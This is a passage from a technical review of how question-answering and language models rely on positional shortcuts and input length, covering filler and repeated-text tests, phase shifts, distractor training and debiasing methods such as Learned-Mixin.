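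Some of the fall in scores on FLenQA came from how the models replied. As inputs grew, some models more often said that the text did not contain enough information, which counted as wrong, and some answered "False" too often. BERT's "no answer" replies on QuAC may be a similar problem. A tester should count such replies separately, since they don't show that the model used the wrong part of the text.

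Newer models do much better at this length. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on FLenQA's 3,000-token questions of 82.0 for Phi-4, 90.8 for GPT-4o, and 96.8 to 97.9 for three models that reason before answering. These scores are not for the version with copies, but they leave room for only a small drop due to length in reasoning models at 3,000 tokens.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length in much longer inputs. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems covered simple sums, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They separately asked the models to recite the evidence and question exactly. With MMLU problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000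 exactly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than without the filler.

That filler consisted of essays, which might distract a model. Du and colleagues therefore ran three further tests on Llama and Mistral, a second small open model:

- With blank spaces as filler, both models lost at least 7 percent on every task at 30,000 tokens. The largest loss was 48 percent.
- With the spaces moved in front of the evidence, so that the question came directly after it, the losses reached 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral.
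- With the filler hidden from attention, the models could use only the evidence and the question, but the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens. Scores fell by 7.9 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens.

The blank spaces affected larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task at 30,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and gained 6.2 on the mathematics problems. Claude's published results include a loss of 67.6 points on MMLU, but its figures for the sums and the programming tasks are identical at every length, so the results may contain an error.

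### Hiding the filler is not a neutral test

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added a comparison that the hidden-filler test lacked, with the same filler left visible at the same positions. Without that comparison, the hidden-filler result seems to prove that length alone harms performance, because the visible text is unchanged.

Liu's task is simple retrieval. One sentence gives a code, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and at the end of the input the model has to supply the number. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, but only 48 to 54 percent of the time with the filler hidden.

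Hiding text therefore lowered scores far more than showing it. Liu attributes this to the long gap that hidden text leaves in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. This is plausible, and it means that the losses in Du's hidden-filler test can't be attributed to length alone. The effect also varies between models, as hidden filler lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's scores much less.

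Blank spaces are not neutral either. Liu compared several kinds of filler on MMLU, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler, for a total of 4,096 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9 |
| Blank spaces | 36.0 |

Neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points, while spaces lowered it by 23.1. Some of the drops that Du and colleagues found with spaces may therefore be specific to spaces.

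Length therefore seems to have little effect on a model's ability to find a stated fact. Four of Liu's five models kept an accuracy of at least 97 percent with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and the fifth, OLMo-2-1B, was still right 91 percent of the time at about 2,000. It is still unclear whether length alone hurts reasoning. Liu did not test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and accuracy on FLenQA fell when the added text was ordinary and visible. Choosing an answer span is usually closer to finding a stated fact than to reasoning, so length alone is unlikely to explain a large fall in a repeated-text test that adds a few hundred words.

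The one neutral filler made of repetition is also some evidence against the unfamiliar-text explanation. Thousands of copies of an irrelevant sentence look nothing like normal text, yet they did almost no harm. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports mixed results for diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks called masks. To test whether extra masks do harm only because they are a long run of identical tokens, it replaced them with repeated dots. In two versions of the model LLaDA, extra masks lowered scores by up to 23 and 27 points, and dots by only 3 and 10. In another model, Dream, the two had similar effects. Repetition can therefore be harmless in one model and harmful in another, so a tester has to measure its effect in each model.

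### Competing text does more harm

Added text is more likely to hurt when it resembles the evidence. Part of the reason lies in how attention works. A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the evidence gets the share

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, and 1,000 neutral tokens each have a score of 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026 and e⁰ is 1, the evidence gets 22,026 / 23,026, or 96 percent of the attention. If three competing tokens with scores of 9 replace the neutral tokens, each adds about 8,103 to the denominator. The evidence then gets 22,026 / 46,335, or 48 percent, and the three competitors get 52 percent, compared with 4 percent for the 1,000 neutral tokens.

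Under the formula, neutral text is harmless only if its scores are low enough to offset its length. With 32,000 neutral tokens at a score of 0, for example, the share would fall to 41 percent.

Liu measured this share in 126,473 trials. In each model, the logarithm of 1/a* accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, compared with 2 to 8 percent for the logarithm of the length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 0.35, and below that the losses rose steeply. These results are correlations, because Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed too.

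When Liu filled the context with other sentences about secret codes, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This drop exaggerates the effect of competition, because many of the added sentences gave a different code for the same word. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes for the river and no way to tell which was correct, so a lower score does not show poor reading. In shorter contexts with no rival code, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent, and sentences about other words hardly reduced it.

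Other studies found competition without contradictions:

- In Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues' *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 100 percent with about 20,000 tokens of unrelated filler. It fell when the filler had the same format as the evidence, although the names in the two rarely overlapped.
- Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used SQuAD questions. The model got one excerpt with the answer and 19 without it, all 50 words long. In one condition, all 19 were the closest matches that a search program could find for the question. In the other, 15 of them were poor matches.

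The results from Repantis and colleagues are the most relevant here because SQuAD is an extractive dataset and the two conditions were almost the same length.

| Excerpts in the prompt | F1, Phi-2 | F1, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 70.4 | 68.3 |
| 19 close matches added | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| 4 close and 15 poor matches added | 51.6 | 45.5 |

Weakening most of the competitors recovered about 23 percent of the loss in each model. This shows that competition matters at a fixed length, but length may not have caused the other 77 percent, because four close matches remained. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only 2.0 points of F1 instead of 6.8, so the size of the effect also depends on how the excerpts are cut.

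A few strong competing passages can cause most of the loss in score. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input length fixed and varied the share of competing passages. Liu lists this study as using repeated text for neutral filler, but the repeated text was a stock line about green grass, a blue sky and a yellow sun, not text from the passage. The competing passages were Wikipedia texts related to the question, and GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B with inputs of 128,000 tokens, replacing the first tenth of the filler with competing passages caused 58 percent of the total loss.

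Gao and colleagues explain this with the same attention formula. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that find relevant text, competing passages scored on average 5.83 higher than the repeated line. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one competing token gets as much attention as about 340 tokens of the repeated line. When competing text makes up a tenth of the filler, it already gets about 97 percent of the attention that goes to filler, so adding more makes less difference.

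But length mattered in this study too. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, most of them in competing passages, and gradually removed those passages. In another, they started with mostly random Wikipedia passages and removed those. Until the input had shrunk to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments. If competing passages take almost all the attention, removing random ones should barely help. So either random passages take much more attention than the repeated line, or long inputs lower accuracy in some way that this formula doesn't capture.

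These results suggest when a copy should lower the score of a model that reads the content. A copy of the sentence about opening a bakery is a weak competitor for "What did she sell?", since it names no goods, but a much stronger one for "Anything else?". A tester can check this by recording which wrong answers the model chose. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, using school mathematics problems placed among other problems. When the target problem was in the middle of the input, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent when the target was at the end.

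The same study shows how much the placement of a copy can matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used inputs of 8,000 tokens and put a second copy of the target problem beside the first, in the middle of the input, or at the end. They tested each model on 50 problems per condition, using the filler that lowered its score most.

| Accuracy (%) | One copy, middle | Two copies, middle | One in the middle, one at the end |
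|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 72 | 96 |

The texts in the last two columns have the same words and nearly the same length, so any difference in score between them comes from where the copy is. The copy's position caused the whole fall in score for Qwen2.5-7B, while repetition alone caused most of the fall for Kimi k2.5.

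The harm from irrelevant text seems to depend less on its position. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports experiments that placed irrelevant text before, after or in the middle of a query. The probability of the correct answer fell by about the same amount in each case, and text longer than about 50 tokens did no further damage. A tester who wants to move a copy out of the gap should therefore try more than one place, because the effect of a helpful copy may depend more on position than the effect of a distracting one.

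### Renumbering positions without changing a word

Copies also give every later word a higher position number, which changes how BERT represents it. A model could score lower because of this shift alone, without using the distance between answers.

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, devised a way to test this, which they call a phase shift. Normally, the model's input for the word at position i is

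xᵢ = word vector + position vector pᵢ.

After a shift of k, it is

xᵢ = word vector + position vector pᵢ₊ₖ.

With k = 100, the words "Maria Lund opened" get positions 101, 102 and 103 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The text and the distances between its words stay the same. Sinha and colleagues kept the special token that opens the input at its usual position because moving it did extra harm.

The first test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Shifting the positions made GPT-2, OPT and BART much less accurate but had little effect on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. GPT-2 assigned more than 70 percent of the sentences their highest probability when the positions were not shifted.

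The OPT models also did worse on most of six question-answering and classification tasks, and larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, were no more robust than small ones. Five worked examples in the prompt reduced the drop in scores but didn't eliminate it. Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned models with one shift and tested them with another. Average scores fell on all three tasks they tried, so fine-tuning can make a model depend on the positions it was trained on.

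This is unlikely to explain BERT's fall on QuAC. The position-blind BERT was tested on the same shifted words, and its score fell only a little. The fine-tuning tasks in Sinha's study had inputs of at most 128 tokens, which left the later positions untrained, but QuAC passages are long enough to train most of them. FlowQA has no position numbers to shift, so the explanation does not apply to it.

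Most current open language models use relative encodings such as rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not their absolute positions. A phase shift preserves these distances, so it should change nothing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for 33 public models in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. A shift of 256 positions lowered the accuracy of models with absolute encodings by up to 52 percentage points. The accuracy of models with RoPE or ALiBi, another relative encoding, changed by at most 0.03 points.

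Passing a phase-shift test is therefore little evidence about whether a model uses a positional shortcut. A model that always chose the sentence after the previous answer would pass perfectly, because the shift doesn't change the order of the sentences.

The same reasoning helps explain the hidden-filler results. Llama and Mistral use RoPE, so moving the evidence and the question together would have made almost no difference. Du and colleagues put the hidden tokens between the two, which increased the distance. Their test probably measured the effect of a long gap in the numbering, not of length as such. Liu's results show that the gap itself can disrupt a model, so the method is not an ideal test of distance even though it adds no text.

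### Choosing the test arms

A test arm is one version of the altered input. Comparing several arms can separate the explanations that a single fall in score leaves open. For example, a tester could prepare these versions of the bakery passage for the question "What did she sell?", whose answer comes directly after the previous one:

- **Copy of the answer.** The sentence about opening a bakery appears again, unmarked, in the gap between the two answers. This is the usual repeated-text test.
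- **Copy of an unrelated sentence.** "In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo" goes in the gap instead. It also has eight words, so the length is the same. The sentence about the fire would be a bad choice, because moving it would change what "six years later" refers to.
- **New neutral text.** "Her brother painted the sign above the door" goes in the gap. It has eight words too, but repeats nothing.
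- **Marked copy.** The copy of the bakery sentence is in the gap again, and the marker covers both it and the original.
- **Mark moved to the copy.** The words are the same, but the marker covers only the copy.
- **Copy outside the gap.** An unmarked copy of the bakery sentence goes at the end of the passage, so the distance between the two answers does not change.
- **Renumbered positions.** The words stay as they were, and every position number goes up by eight.

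Shuffling the sentences would also change the distances, without adding any text. Chiang and colleagues shuffled CoQA passages, but only for models without the marker. FlowQA lost 5.1 points and SDNet lost 5.6, slightly more than they lost with copies. Shuffling creates its own problems, because it separates pronouns from the names they refer to and puts events out of order.

If a language model has no marker, the copy outside the gap can partly replace the position-blind control, because it adds the same words without separating the answers. The arms that change the marks don't apply to such a model.

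The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies. Several may apply to a real model, so the size of each fall in score matters, as well as whether it occurs.

| Test arm | Model follows distance | Longer input hurts | Unmarked copy is a new candidate | Repeated text is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the answer | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Copy of an unrelated sentence | Fall | Same fall | Little change | Fall |
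| New neutral text | Fall | Same fall | Little change | Little change |
| Marked copy | Little change | Same fall | Little change | Fall |
| Mark moved to the copy | Little change | Same fall | Fall | Fall |
| Copy outside the gap | Little change | Same fall | Fall | Fall |
| Renumbered positions | No change | No change | No change | No change |

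## How do models learn positional shortcuts, and can training remove them?

Models learn positional shortcuts when answers in the training data tend to appear in predictable positions. Training can remove much of this dependence, either by spreading the answers more evenly across positions or by pairing the model with a fixed description of the positional pattern. Both methods can reduce accuracy somewhat on questions where the pattern holds. The studies of these methods did not test them on repeated text, so their effect on the shortcut in QuAC is still uncertain.

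### Why QuAC rewards position more than CoQA

Chiang and colleagues attribute the QuAC shortcut partly to the dataset's "Anything else?" questions. The next sentence of the article can often answer these questions, and they contain almost no words that a model could match to the passage. But they make up only 11 percent of QuAC, which is too few to explain the whole drop in performance on the repeated-text test.

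Pronouns in QuAC questions often don't stop a model from relying on location, even though it should have to work out who "he" or "she" is. In many conversations, every such pronoun refers to the person the article is about, so a model that ignores the pronoun loses nothing. Other pronouns refer to something in the previous answer. Because neighbouring sentences tend to mention the same people and things, a model can often find the next answer by searching near the previous one.

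The instructions to QuAC's crowd workers may have strengthened the pattern by encouraging long conversations with few unanswerable questions. The students couldn't see the text, so their safest choice was to ask about something close to what the teacher had just said. Chiang and colleagues doubt that people looking for information behave this way, and recommend more realistic ways of collecting conversations.

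CoQA's answers are much shorter than QuAC's, so a gap of 15 words is about one answer length in QuAC but more than five in CoQA. A short answer is also easier to find using only the sentence that contains it. The test with shuffled CoQA sentences was meant to check this. Without the previous-answer marker, FlowQA's score fell only from 76.8 to 71.7 F1 and SDNet's from 75.7 to 70.1. In the shuffled story about Cotton the kitten, the opening sentence comes last, but readers can still learn from it that Cotton was white.

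The models evidently needed little information from sentence order. This helps to explain why CoQA models rely less on the previous answer's position, but there is no matching test on QuAC, where shuffling might do no more harm than it did on CoQA. The other explanations are also untested. For example, retraining FlowQA on QuAC without the "Anything else?" questions would show whether it still depends on the marker.

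### Training on answers in one place

QuAC and CoQA differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause. Ko and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on SQuAD, where each question stands alone. They kept only 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions, those whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. They trained models on this set and on a random sample of the same size, then tested them on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence.

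The three models were BERT, an older recurrent model called BiDAF, and XLNet, which encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions.

| Training questions | BiDAF (F1) | BERT (F1) | XLNet (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

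BERT learned to answer questions mainly from the first sentence of a passage. It scored 85.81 when the answer was there and 12.12 when it was elsewhere. XLNet's relative encoding helped a little, but XLNet still scored only 16.77 when the answer was outside the first sentence.

The last row of the table shows that the selected questions were not simply poor training material. Shuffling the sentences spread the same answers across the passage and recovered most of the lost score. Cutting off each training passage after its first sentence worked nearly as well, giving 81.18 for BERT, even though every answer was still in the first sentence. This is probably because the training passages no longer had later sentences that never contained the answer, so BERT didn't learn to avoid them.

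Cutting training passages short or scrambling them is not a good general remedy for positional shortcuts, because a model can't learn to combine information across sentences from such passages. Finer patterns, such as the position of the answer within its sentence, may also remain.

The same thing happened with other sentences. BERT scored 43.14 after training on answers in the second sentence, and 66.69 after training on answers in the fifth or later. The effect is weaker further into the passage because the starting point of a fifth sentence varies widely between passages. Ko and colleagues also found the problem in NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and NaturalQuestions, which uses real Google searches.

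### Distance from words in the question

A model can also look for answers near words that appear in the question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, tested this shortcut by measuring how far each answer is from the nearest shared word. Let the answer run from word s to word e of a sentence, and let word j of the sentence also occur in the question. The distance of that shared word from the answer is

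- j − s if it comes before the answer
- 0 if it is inside the answer
- j − e if it comes after the answer

The relative position d is measured from the answer to the nearest word that also appears in the question. Suppose the question is "Where did she move the business?" and the sentence is "In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo." The shared words are "she", "the" and "business". "Business" is the closest to the answer, "Oslo", and comes two words before it, so d = −2. This measure is different from the answer distance in a conversation.

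In SQuAD, d is usually close to zero. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on subsets with particular values of d and compared its F1 scores across the development set:

| Training questions | Score at d = −1 | Score at d = 0 | Score at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 |
| d of −1 or less | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 |
| d = 0 | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 |
| d of 1 or more | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 |

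A model trained only on questions with answers to the right of a shared word did almost as well as usual on questions of that kind, but about 21 points worse when the answer was just to the left of one. The training subsets had 21,000 to 33,000 questions, and there was no random sample of equal size for comparison, so a small part of these losses may come from having less training data. But having less data can't explain why the losses were so much larger at unfamiliar distances.

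The losses are also much smaller than in Ko's experiment. One plausible reason is that the position of a shared word is a subtler cue than the first sentence of a passage, and the model has to compare the passage with the question to find that word.

### Models learn position first

In real data, several shortcuts often lead to the same answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that three different rules could all solve:

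- Look in the first sentence.
- Look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Choose the only name, date or other entity of the type that the question asks for.

They then tested the models on questions where only one of the rules worked. On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the models did best on questions where the answer was in the first sentence and the other rules failed. Their scores on these questions rose sharply within the first few hundred training steps. The models also did better when one of the other rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

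Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by training a model on a small part of a dataset, using it to predict the next part, and repeating this with ever larger parts. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to a total, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a model that learns quickly has a low total. For BERT on NaturalQuestions, the total was 6,280 bits when only the first-sentence rule worked, compared with 12,240 for word matching and 11,760 for type matching. Position was also the easiest shortcut for BERT on SQuAD, but word matching was easier for RoBERTa there.

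The shortcut of looking for answers in the first sentence is easy both to learn and to counter. Shinoda's team trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied how many had answers outside the first sentence. When about 70 percent did, BERT scored equally well on both kinds of question. With a higher share, its scores on first-sentence questions fell. For the word-matching and type-matching shortcuts, a gap in scores remained at almost every mixture.

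The ordinary SQuAD training set is already close to this balance, with about 68 percent of its answers outside the first sentence. That fits Ko's results, in which BERT trained on the full set scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the others. A dataset can therefore have a clear positional skew without producing a measurable shortcut.

### Distractors can teach a new shortcut

Adding difficult examples to the training data can create a positional shortcut. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a distracting sentence at the end of the passage could easily fool SQuAD models. The sentence resembles the question but concerns something else and contains a wrong answer. The obvious remedy was to train on passages with such sentences.

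Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, showed why this fails if the distractor is always in the same place. They added altered passages to SQuAD, making up a fifth of the training data, and varied only the distractor's position. The table gives the F1 scores of a strong recurrent model on passages with a distractor at the end or the beginning.

| Place of the distractor in training | Tested with it last | Tested with it first |
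|---|---|---|
| Always last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Always first | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Always in the middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Without altered training passages, the model scored about 42 whether the distractor came first or last in the test passages. Training with the distractor always last raised the score when it was also last in the test, but much of the gain disappeared when the distractor moved to the front. The model had largely learned to ignore the last sentence. Compared with always-last training, placing the distractor at random during training lowered the score by about 3 points when the test distractor was last and raised it by 25 when it was first.

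Wang and Bansal also varied the wrong answers, because the original method used the same one for every answer of a given type, such as "Chicago" for any place. With both changes, the model scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four altered test sets, but its score on normal passages fell from 84.65 to 83.49. Marking synonyms and antonyms in the input raised it to 84.49.

Training a model on repeated text carries the same risk. If a copy always comes directly after the original answer, the model can learn to skip one sentence and choose the next. In the bakery passage, a program with that rule would do perfectly on the altered version and fail on the original. Developers who train on repeated text should vary the number and position of the copies, and test with arrangements that did not occur in training.

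### Training with a fixed model of the pattern

Moving text around is not the only option. Ko and colleagues adapted a method from 2019 by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer that leaves the passages unchanged. It trains the main model together with a bias model, a fixed rule that describes where the answers tend to be. The steps are:

1. Count where the answers lie in the training data and give each word i of a passage a fixed score bᵢ. If all the answers are in the first sentence, bᵢ is 1 for words in that sentence and 0 for all others.
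2. For each training question, let the main model compute the probability pᵢ that the answer starts at word i.
3. Combine the two as p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g × bᵢ). The softmax function raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one.
4. Adjust the main model to make p̂ higher for the correct word. The fixed scores don't change.
5. After training, discard the fixed scores and answer questions with p alone.

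The procedure for the last word of the answer is the same. In the simple version, Bias Product, g is always 1. In Learned-Mixin, the main model learns during training to compute a positive value of g for each question.

The method works because the bias model has already ruled out most of the later sentences, so the main model has little reason to learn to avoid them. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that the question is "What did Lund open?", and that early in training the main model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four words in the bakery passage. A training step changes the model's score for each word in proportion to 1 − p̂ᵢ for the correct word and −p̂ᵢ for a wrong one:

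| Word | Sentence | No bias model | g = 1 | g = 7.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| Bergen | 1 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| buns | 2 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.0003 |
| Oslo | 3 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.0003 |

Without a bias model, every training question pushes down the scores of words in later sentences, so the main model can learn to avoid those sentences altogether. With a bias model and g = 7.42, this push nearly disappears. The main model still has to learn to prefer "bakery" to "Bergen", which requires using the question.

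The value 7.42 is the average that Ko and colleagues observed in BERT's training. It multiplies the weight of each word in the first sentence by e^7.42, or about 1,670, compared with only 2.7 when g is 1. This helps to explain their results, which are F1 scores for BERT after training on first-sentence answers:

| Training method | First-sentence answers | Other answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
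| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Bias Product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

Learned-Mixin closed about 93 percent of the gap between models trained on the skewed set and those trained on a random sample of equal size. Bias Product had little effect. This may be due to the scale of the fixed scores rather than the method, because Ko and colleagues used the frequencies 1 and 0 where the original formula uses log probabilities. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the original formula would have ruled out the later sentences completely.

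The bias model also has to describe the pattern well. When Ko and colleagues counted answers by word position instead of by sentence, even Learned-Mixin reached only 38.59.

### Random position numbers

Ko and colleagues tried a simpler remedy with the random position numbers in the table. Instead of numbering BERT's tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, they drew 384 numbers at random from 1 to 512, sorted them, and assigned them to the tokens in order. This was meant to stop the model from learning fixed positions. It changes the gaps between the numbers, unlike the phase shift that Sinha and colleagues applied to models that were already trained.

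It raised the overall score by 13 points, far less than Learned-Mixin did, and lowered the score on first-sentence answers by 5 points. This is probably because sorting preserves most of the cue. On average, token 30 gets the number 40 and token 300 gets the number 400, so low numbers still indicate the beginning of the passage. A model can also use word order to tell where the first sentence ends.

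### What the remedy costs

Learned-Mixin lowered BERT's score on questions answered in the first sentence by less than a point, but it lowered BiDAF's from 72.91 to 66.79 and XLNet's from 87.24 to 82.05. On other questions, BiDAF and XLNet gained 56 and 61 points respectively. The method worked less well on NewsQA, where it raised the score of BERT trained on first-sentence answers from 27.99 to 44.50, compared with 69.94 for BERT trained on the full dataset.

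When Ko and colleagues applied the method to the whole SQuAD training set, BERT's score fell only slightly, from 88.63 to 88.44. This suggests that the method does little harm, but it doesn't show that the method helps, because BERT had no first-sentence shortcut to remove when trained on the full set.

A more practical difficulty is that someone has to know the pattern before writing down the fixed scores. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda and colleagues avoided this by training the bias model instead. Its only input for each word in the passage is whether that word also occurs in the question, so it can learn only where answers lie relative to the shared words. They then froze this model and used it with Learned-Mixin.

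For BERT trained on answers to the right of a shared word, the score at d = 1 rose from 71.62 to 82.66, recovering about half of what it had lost. The score at d = −1, which was familiar from training, fell from 88.38 to 86.25. The largest drop, from 89.44 to 84.33, was at d = 2 after training on answers to the left of a shared word.

A badly chosen bias model can lower scores sharply. Shinoda and colleagues also tried a handwritten rule that allowed only words next to a shared word. With Bias Product, the rule cut the score at d = 1 from 71.62 to 25.23. It left so few candidates that the main model may never have learned to reject the others.

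The same approach could work for conversations. The bias model would receive the positions of the previous answers, but no words from the passage or the question, and would learn where the next answer usually lies. The main model would then be less likely to learn that pattern. It would probably score lower on ordinary QuAC questions, because the location of the previous answer is useful there. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on whether the model's future users will ask questions the way QuAC's questioners did.

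### Other ways to mark previous answers

Another option is to change how a conversational model receives the conversation history. In *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering*, Gekhman and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of doing this on the same language model, Longformer, which can read long inputs without splitting them. They trained on QuAC and tested on QuAC, CoQA, and DoQA, which is a set of conversations based on an online question-and-answer forum.

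One method was Qu and colleagues' previous-answer marker, which uses one vector for all earlier answers. Another was a later version with a separate vector for each earlier turn, so the model can tell the latest answer from older ones. Gekhman's team also proposed MarCQAp, which writes the markers into the passage as text. A symbol such as "<1>" marks the beginning and end of an earlier answer, and the number shows how recent it is.

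| How the model gets the history | F1 on QuAC | F1 with 1% of the training data | Average gain on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 60.4 | 45.0 | – |
| Earlier questions and answers as text | 65.8 | 43.9 | 11.4% |
| One vector for all earlier answers | 69.0 | 44.5 | 7.2% |
| One vector per turn | 69.8 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Markers in the text (MarCQAp) | 70.2 | 48.2 | 19.6% |

The last column gives the average improvement over the model with no history, as a percentage of that model's score, in five subject areas from CoQA and three from DoQA.

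Marking answers by turn gave the best QuAC score of the existing methods but transferred poorly. On DoQA's cooking questions, it scored 45.6, while the model with no history scored 46.9. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the vectors it adds need a lot of training data and overfit to QuAC. Text markers need no new vectors, which could explain why they do better with little data and on unfamiliar subjects. On QuAC, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

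MarCQAp may still use the positional shortcut even though it transfers better. Answers cluster near the previous answer in CoQA too, so a model that looked nearby would keep some of its advantage there. Gekhman's tests confirm that the markers' positions matter most. With 10 percent of the training data, the model scored 52.9 without history, 53.8 with markers in random places, 59.6 with unnumbered markers around the earlier answers, and 61.3 with numbered ones. The unnumbered markers provided about 80 percent of the gain from numbered markers. Adding the full text of the conversation brought no significant improvement.

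As with the previous-answer marker, the model could be using either the marked words or their location. In one example, the question asks for other critics of the writer Norman Finkelstein, and only MarCQAp chose a correct name that was further from the earlier answers, but a single example can't show which of the two the model uses. Text markers would be easy to test with repeated text, because the tester could put them around the original answer, the copy, or both.

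### Fine-tuning since 2025

Newer models still learn positional shortcuts when their fine-tuning data are skewed. The most thorough recent evidence comes from dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing a vector for the query with a vector for each document. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight language models of different designs as retrievers. They trained four versions of each model on data where the relevant text was always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each place. Every version had about 41,000 training examples and the same mix of document lengths.

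In all eight models, retrieval worked best when the relevant text was in the same part of the passage as in training. One version of the test uses SQuAD passages and scores document rankings from 0 to 1. When the relevant text was near the beginning, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When it was far into the passage, the model scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. Even a model with no explicit position encoding showed the same pattern, although it can still get some information about position from the order in which it processes the words.

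Yu and colleagues measured dependence on position as 1 − (lowest score / highest score) across positions, which is 0 if position makes no difference. Balanced training reduced it by 56 to 87 percent compared with the worst skewed version of each model. In GPT-2-medium, for instance, it fell from 0.592 to 0.080. Average performance hardly suffered, as the balanced version was the best of the four or within 0.007 of the best.

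Averaged over three standard test sets, however, the versions trained on beginnings scored higher than the balanced ones, 0.393 against 0.345. In two of these sets, most of the relevant text is near the beginning of the documents. In the third, SciFact, it is more spread out, and the balanced versions scored higher. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the model with the stronger shortcut, which is much the same problem as with QuAC.

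Balanced training may not be enough to remove positional shortcuts in longer inputs. In *PERK*, Chen, Romanou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to find the right programming command in a collection of documents 4,000 or 8,000 tokens long. When the relevant document was always in the same place during training, accuracy fell almost to zero on tests that put it elsewhere. Training with random placement worked better, but accuracy still dropped considerably on tests where the relevant document was always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end.

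Their alternative, PERK, removes most of the positional information. It cuts the input into short segments and, before answering, briefly trains a small set of extra weights on all of them as an unordered batch. The model then answers from these weights without seeing the text again. After training with random placement, moving the relevant document changed PERK's accuracy by at most 1 or 2 points. But PERK did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the document was always at the beginning or always at the end in both training and testing. An unordered batch could also be a poor choice for a story or a biography, where the order of events matters.

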